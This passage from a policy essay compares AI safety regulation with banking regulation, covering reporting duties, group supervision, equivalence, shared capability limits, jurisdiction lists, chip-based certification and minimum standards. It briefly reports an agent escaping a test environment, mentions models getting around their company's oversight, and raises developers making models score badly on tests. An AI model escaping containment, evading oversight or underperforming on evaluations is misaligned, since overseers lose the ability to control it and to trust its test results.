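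Late data would be a bigger problem in AI than in banking. The FSB published its figures for the end of 2024 nearly a year later. At the recent pace that METR measured, the length of task that AI models can complete would grow tenfold in that time, and to about 1.8 times its current level in three months. Mehta therefore wants to track changes over weeks or a few quarters.

One warning sign is rarely enough to justify a new rule. As an invented example, suppose there is a 5% chance in any year that developers are seriously avoiding a safety rule, and that each sign appears 60% of the time if they are and 20% of the time if they are not.

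| Signs that appear | Chance of serious avoidance |
|---|---|
| None yet checked | 5% |
| One | 14% |
| Two | 32% |
| Three | 59% |

The calculation assumes that the signs are independent, but a single lobbying campaign could produce both exit threats and a promise of light rules. In that case, seeing both would be only slightly stronger evidence than seeing one. Even so, a 14% chance is enough to justify asking a developer for information, because the request does little harm if the alarm is false.

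### What developers would have to report

Regulators could mostly use existing powers to measure how many training runs cluster just below thresholds. The AI Act already requires most providers of general-purpose models to record how much computation they used, even below 10^25 operations, and the Commission can ask for those records. California has no equivalent requirement below 10^26 operations. It could require developers to report any training run above half that amount, without adding other duties.

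California already collects some of the evidence on internal models through SB 53's risk summaries, which Brookings describes as quarterly. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the summaries must cover the risk that a model gets around the company's own oversight. But *SB 53* keeps them confidential and exempts them from the state's public records law. This is reasonable because a summary could reveal trade secrets or weaknesses that an attacker could use.

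The state could publish only whether the gap between internal and released models had widened across the industry. Even that would need care, because readers could infer more about each company from an average of five than they could about any one fund from the FSB's totals. To calculate the gap, the state would need the date each model entered internal use, its main uses and its results on a common set of tests. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, could help. According to CSIS, it has agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI before release. It would miss any model that a developer never planned to release, unless the agreements also covered internal use.

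Reports also need to reach someone who can compare them. According to KPMG's summary of the state laws, incident reports go to an emergency office in California, a financial regulator in New York, and an emergency agency and the Attorney General in Illinois. Mehta notes that neither CAISI nor the Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses chip exports, can require AI incident reports. He proposes a common form that regulators would revise at least once a year. The FSB's trouble with hedge fund data suggests that lawmakers should decide from the start which agencies may share the information reported.

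To detect moves abroad, a regulator would need to know which sites, owned or rented, each developer uses to train or run its most capable models, and which company legally owns each model. To monitor testing, it would need the testers themselves to report their hours and levels of access, since developers have an interest in overstating both.

As private credit showed, a reporting form will not cover a method of avoidance that the people who designed the form did not foresee. Regulators would still need to talk to engineers, cloud providers and former staff, who may hear about a new arrangement long before it appears in a report.

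## What could keep the cycle from weakening safety rules?

A developer gains by moving if (1 − p) × B > F + L, so regulators can discourage moves by changing these terms. A home regulator can raise p, the chance that its rules follow the developer, by supervising the whole company group wherever it operates. Shared minimum standards across several countries reduce B, the burden a developer could escape. Trade restrictions on lenient jurisdictions raise L, the value of the customers and chips a developer would lose by moving there.

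Financial regulators have tried all of these mechanisms. For AI, governments have adopted little beyond market-access rules, and the mechanisms with the widest reach need the United States and China to cooperate. The table starts with those that need the least cooperation between rival states.

| Mechanism | Cooperation needed between rivals | Adopted for AI safety by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
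| Home supervision of a whole group | None | Parts of it, in American state laws |
| Market access for equivalent rules | None | California may accept equivalent federal rules on reporting incidents |
| Shared limits among developers | None if only American companies join | General pledges, no shared limit |
| A list of uncooperative jurisdictions | Little, if large economies outside China agree | Nothing |
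| Certification backed by trade in chips | Some, and more as China makes better chips | Nothing |
| Worldwide minimum standards | The most | Nothing binding |

### Supervising the whole group from home

Consolidated supervision lets a home regulator follow a bank's business abroad, but its effectiveness depends on that regulator. The Icelandic bank Landsbanki took deposits in Britain and the Netherlands through branches, under the name Icesave, and European rules left Iceland to supervise the branches and insure their deposits. When the bank failed in October 2008, Iceland's deposit insurance fund could not repay the more than 400,000 foreign savers, so the British and Dutch governments compensated them. Host regulators have since relied less on home supervision. In 2014 the Federal Reserve required large foreign banks to put their American subsidiaries under an American holding company with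 its own capital.

An AI supervisor with the same reach would know of every model that a group trains or runs, including on rented computers abroad, and could inspect any of them. Its authority would cover a copy in Abu Dhabi as well as the original in Texas, whether or not the developer had released the model. The United States would be the home regulator of most frontier developers and China of most others, so neither would need the other's consent. The supervisor would also have a right to evidence that outsiders, such as METR at Anthropic, now see only with the developer's permission.

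SB 53 partly follows this approach by counting affiliates' revenue and requiring large developers to report on internal deployment. No federal agency has comparable powers over safety, and federal legislation has largely stalled, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026).

A lenient home regulator would weaken this approach. In banking, the solution was to let host regulators refuse entry to badly supervised banks, but a host needs its own powers to do that. The European Commission has such powers. Britain does not, according to *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. The report lists ten gaps in British law, including the lack of a statutory right to access models and the lack of a power to stop them.

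### Market access for equivalent rules

A country can let foreign companies into its market under their home rules if it judges those rules as good as its own. The companies then avoid complying with two sets of rules, and their home government has a reason not to loosen its rules, because its companies could lose the privilege.

American swaps regulators call this substituted compliance. In December 2013 the CFTC accepted many of the rules of Australia, Canada, the EU, Hong Kong, Japan and Switzerland in place of its own. Agreement was harder where the methods differed. The EU and the United States calculated margin differently for clearing houses, which stand between the two sides of a trade and collect margin from both. They argued over this for about three years before settling in February 2016.

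Governments can also use equivalence as a bargaining tool. In mid-2019 the EU let its recognition of Swiss stock exchanges lapse during a dispute over a broader treaty, although Swiss exchange rules had not weakened. Switzerland responded by barring EU exchanges from trading Swiss shares.

SB 53 includes a small domestic version of substituted compliance. California's Office of Emergency Services may let developers report incidents under a federal rule if that rule is substantially equivalent to the state's rule or stricter. The office must withdraw the permission if the federal rule stops qualifying.

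The EU would find it harder to accept SB 53 in place of the AI Act because SB 53 has a higher compute threshold and relies on safety frameworks that developers write themselves.

Other countries' rules would be no easier to compare. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* found that almost all of these jurisdictions address the same four functions in similar terms but differ in nearly everything else. Of the 17 that define which models they cover, 15 rely on a written description or the kind of content a model produces. The other two, the EU and South Korea, combine a property of the model with a numerical trigger. Two countries could therefore both require incident reports, but for different models.

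Recognizing foreign rules as equivalent could itself create a loophole if a regulator accepted weaker rules because they looked similar on paper. Checking whether foreign rules cover known incidents would reduce that risk. For example, SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face, so a country that wanted reports of such attacks would have good reason not to accept California's reporting rule as equivalent.

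### Shared limits among developers

Developers could also agree among themselves not to go beyond a certain point until their safeguards improve. Eighteen large banks made a comparable agreement in October 2014, promising not to cancel their derivatives contracts with one another immediately if one of them failed. The terms were workable, but many of the banks' clients did not want to give up the same right. It took American regulators to extend the terms to everyone else, by requiring the clause in large banks' contracts from 2017.

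In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed on 30 November 2026 shared limits on how capable superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. The proposal leaves out where the first limit should be, who would check compliance and what would happen to a company that broke the rules, as Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

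OpenAI suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = e^(average loss)

The loss for each word, or piece of a word, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the one that came next. If a model always gives the right word a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8, and if the probability is always one in four, its perplexity is 4. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit would be a floor that developers agree not to go below.

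Four days later, Anthropic's chief science officer replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), publishing Anthropic's own figures and welcoming work on shared measures. But perplexity is calculated after the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. It doesn't capture the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to write code or solve scientific problems. Kaplan warned that a limit based on perplexity would be easy to game and would push developers towards more reinforcement learning.

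If the agreed floor is 4, a developer could stop the first stage at 4.1, use the rest of its computing budget on reinforcement learning and end up with a more capable model than a rival at 3.9. This would be categorical arbitrage under a private rule. Adding tests of finished models would make it harder, though developers could then try to make their models score badly.

American competition law is another obstacle, because an agreement among rivals to hold back their products can look like a cartel. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked Washington to mediate talks on such an agreement or permit them through a narrow waiver, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*. In July, more than a thousand employees of AI companies had called for a way to pace development. The Justice Department can already tell companies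 in advance that it does not intend to challenge a plan, but private parties can still sue.

Suspicion of the waiver is fair because a shared limit on the pace of development tends to keep the leading developers ahead. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when Amodei proposed slowing it down. Karpf agrees that commercial competition can become a race to the bottom but doubts that the industry should police itself. Government approval of the terms, open membership and an expiry date would make the agreement less useful as a cartel.

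Amodei has since moved towards legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out five principles for a law: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators working inside companies, speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves, and a slower pace at the frontier. A law could bind a developer that refused to join a private agreement, and competition law would be much less of an obstacle than it is to such an agreement.

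Restraint by one company has not lasted, which strengthens the case for a collective rule. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training if its models' dangerous abilities outran its safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, arguing that stopping while others continued could leave less careful developers to set the pace. Amodei still calls a general pause infeasible and undesirable, though he writes that Anthropic would stop if it believed nobody could build AI safely.

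OpenAI did pause the training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a test environment, and it says this came "at a real competitive cost". But the pause was short, and OpenAI had an immediate problem to fix. Neither company's record shows that a developer would stay behind its rivals for long because of a danger that had not yet appeared.

So far, developers have signed only general pledges. On 29 September, Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence,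 Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering giving the accord legal force.

In December, companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia signed the Dumfries House Principles, ten commitments that resulted from a meeting with King Charles III. The Ditchley Foundation, a nonprofit, drafted them, LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*.

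### Naming uncooperative jurisdictions

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries set up in 1989 to fight money laundering, publishes lists of jurisdictions with weak controls. It cannot fine anyone, but banks elsewhere respond to its lists by checking customers from listed countries more carefully or no longer serving them. In 2000 and 2001 the FATF named 23 jurisdictions as non-cooperative. By October 2006 it had removed them all, after they changed their laws or practices.

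In an IMF working paper, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold (2021) estimated that being on the "grey list" of countries under closer monitoring reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. That is a large penalty, but the estimate is uncertain because countries are often added to the list when investors already have other reasons to leave. An earlier study of international bank flows by Balakina, D'Andrea and Masciandaro (2017) found no general penalty.

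Governments can also get off a list by passing laws they barely enforce. The FATF responded in 2013 by starting to grade countries separately on whether their rules work in practice.

An AI list could name places that let developers run large data centres without basic duties such as reporting incidents. Cloud companies, insurers and chip sellers in participating countries would then have to make extra checks before doing business there. Listing can influence the kind of country that might attract developers. The FATF put the United Arab Emirates, where OpenAI and its partners are building a data centre, on its grey list in March 2022 and removed it less than two years later, after the country had tightened its enforcement.

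A list like the FATF's may not constrain powerful countries. In 2016 FATF assessors gave the United States the lowest possible grade for its rules on identifying companies' real owners, but the FATF did not list it. Most of the world's AI computing power is in the United States, so a similar list for AI that left it out would miss most frontier training. Such a list could still discourage a small country from advertising itself as a haven.

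### Certifying countries and controlling chips

In August 2023 Robert Trager and 11 co-authors went further in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposing that countries set up an International AI Organization to certify that each member's government enforced agreed safety standards. Each government would regulate its own companies, so foreign inspectors would need less access to trade secrets.

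Members would enforce the certificate through trade. They would ban imports of goods made using AI from uncertified places, and they could also refuse to sell those places specialised chips. A country might have to adopt both bans to earn a certificate. Each new member would then make it more costly to stay outside, much as the joint American and British capital standard did for banks in 1987.

In aviation, for example, the United States checks whether other governments supervise their airlines to international standards. If a government falls short, its airlines cannot add routes to the United States. Mexico lost its top rating in May 2021 and regained it in September 2023, after changing its aviation law. Its government had a strong reason to comply because Mexican airlines stood to gain from expanding in the American market.

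Access to chips could provide similar pressure as long as a few allied countries control the supply. A country that lost access would keep the chips it already had, so the effect would build up over time. If its competitors doubled their computing power every year, a country that started level with them and could not make or smuggle chips would have half their computing power after one year and an eighth after three. A developer could still run a finished model there.

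The import ban would be harder to enforce. AI now contributes to so many products that customs officers could not realistically trace it through every supply chain. Members could start with AI services and the companies that sell them, which are easier to identify.

China's position is the larger difficulty. China would probably see certification under an American-led system as another attempt to hold it back, and a ban on foreign chips will matter less to it if its own improve. A smaller group could start without China and still cover most of the current supply of advanced chips, but China's developers would remain outside it. The United States would also have to let an international body judge its supervision of AI safety. American chip controls show that governments can restrict this trade, though the controls depend on a customer's nationality and links to China, not on whether a country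 supervises AI safety.

### Agreeing on minimum standards

A minimum standard can prevent arbitrage even if it is weaker than the strictest country's rules. In the earlier invented example, a developer could escape a $400 million burden by spending $250 million to move. If every possible destination imposed at least $200 million of the same burden, the developer could save at most $200 million, so it would lose money by moving even if it were certain to escape the stricter rules.

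Competition between regulators can do a lot of harm without such a floor, at least in theory. Agur's *Regulatory Competition and Bank Risk Taking* models regulators that compete to supervise more banks. When the model is fitted to realistic figures, reform could halve the bank default rate.

*Competition among regulators and credit market integration* (Dell'Ariccia and Marquez, 2006) examines which countries would agree to a common regulator. In the model, each regulator cares about the stability and profits of its own banks but ignores the benefits that stricter rules would bring to its neighbours, so all of them set standards too low. A common regulator corrects this but has to apply the same standard everywhere, even where countries want different ones. An earlier version, *Competition Among Regulators* (Marquez and Dell'Ariccia, 2001), found that the benefits of centralising grow as financial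 systems become more integrated, and that the drawbacks shrink as countries become more alike.

A simpler example, again with invented numbers, shows the trade-off. Suppose each country's benefit is

b × s + 4 × t − s²/2

where s is its own standard, t is the other country's standard and b is how much it values strictness at home. Acting alone, each country does best by setting s equal to b. The common standard that gives the two countries the largest total benefit is the average of their b values plus 4.

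| Standards chosen alone | Best common standard | Stricter country's gain | Laxer country's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | 14 | 8 | 8 |
| 10.5 and 9.5 | 14 | 11.9 | 3.9 |
| 12 and 8 | 14 | 22 | −10 |

When the countries differ most, the laxer one would refuse to join, even though the two together would gain 12. The stricter country could persuade the laxer one to join by offering it something worth more than 10, such as access to chips or a market. It could also threaten to take away access that the laxer country already has.

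The United States, the EU and China look more like the last row. A group such as the EU, Britain, Canada and South Korea would probably agree more easily, but it has few frontier developers and little of the world's computing power, so it would have to rely on access to its customers as leverage.

Countries also have to apply what they agree. In 2012 the Basel Committee began having officials from some member countries grade other members' banking rules against the Basel text, and it published the grades. Several governments corrected their rules during their reviews. But the Committee cannot punish those that don't. In 2014 it graded the EU's capital rules "materially non-compliant", the second-lowest of four grades, partly because they exempted many derivatives from a capital charge, but the EU kept the exemption.

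Banks can apply the same rule differently, so comparing laws is also not enough. In 2013 the Committee asked banks to assess the risk of the same hypothetical loans. Differences in their answers could move a bank's reported capital ratio as much as two percentage points above or below a 10% benchmark. Besides comparing laws, a review of AI rules would therefore need to compare what several regulators or auditors find when they assess the same model.

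Britain is trying to start such an agreement. It will lead the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham has proposed a Manchester Compact covering human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government wants international agreement before it introduces its own AI law. The parliamentary committee lists mandatory incident reporting and independent verification of safety claims among the gaps in Britain's own rules, so Britain would be asking other countries to accept duties it does not yet impose.

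Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the plan needs both the United States and China. American support looks doubtful. Altman and Amodei called for global cooperation at the United Nations in September, but Trump had said the United States "rejects" such an approach, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026).

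Governments have made more progress on narrower forms of cooperation. Britain and Canada agreed in October to share information on frontier risks, explore joint evaluations of models and work together on technical standards, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). The White House has also taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline could let each government learn of an accident in the other country before it spread, though it would not set a minimum standard.
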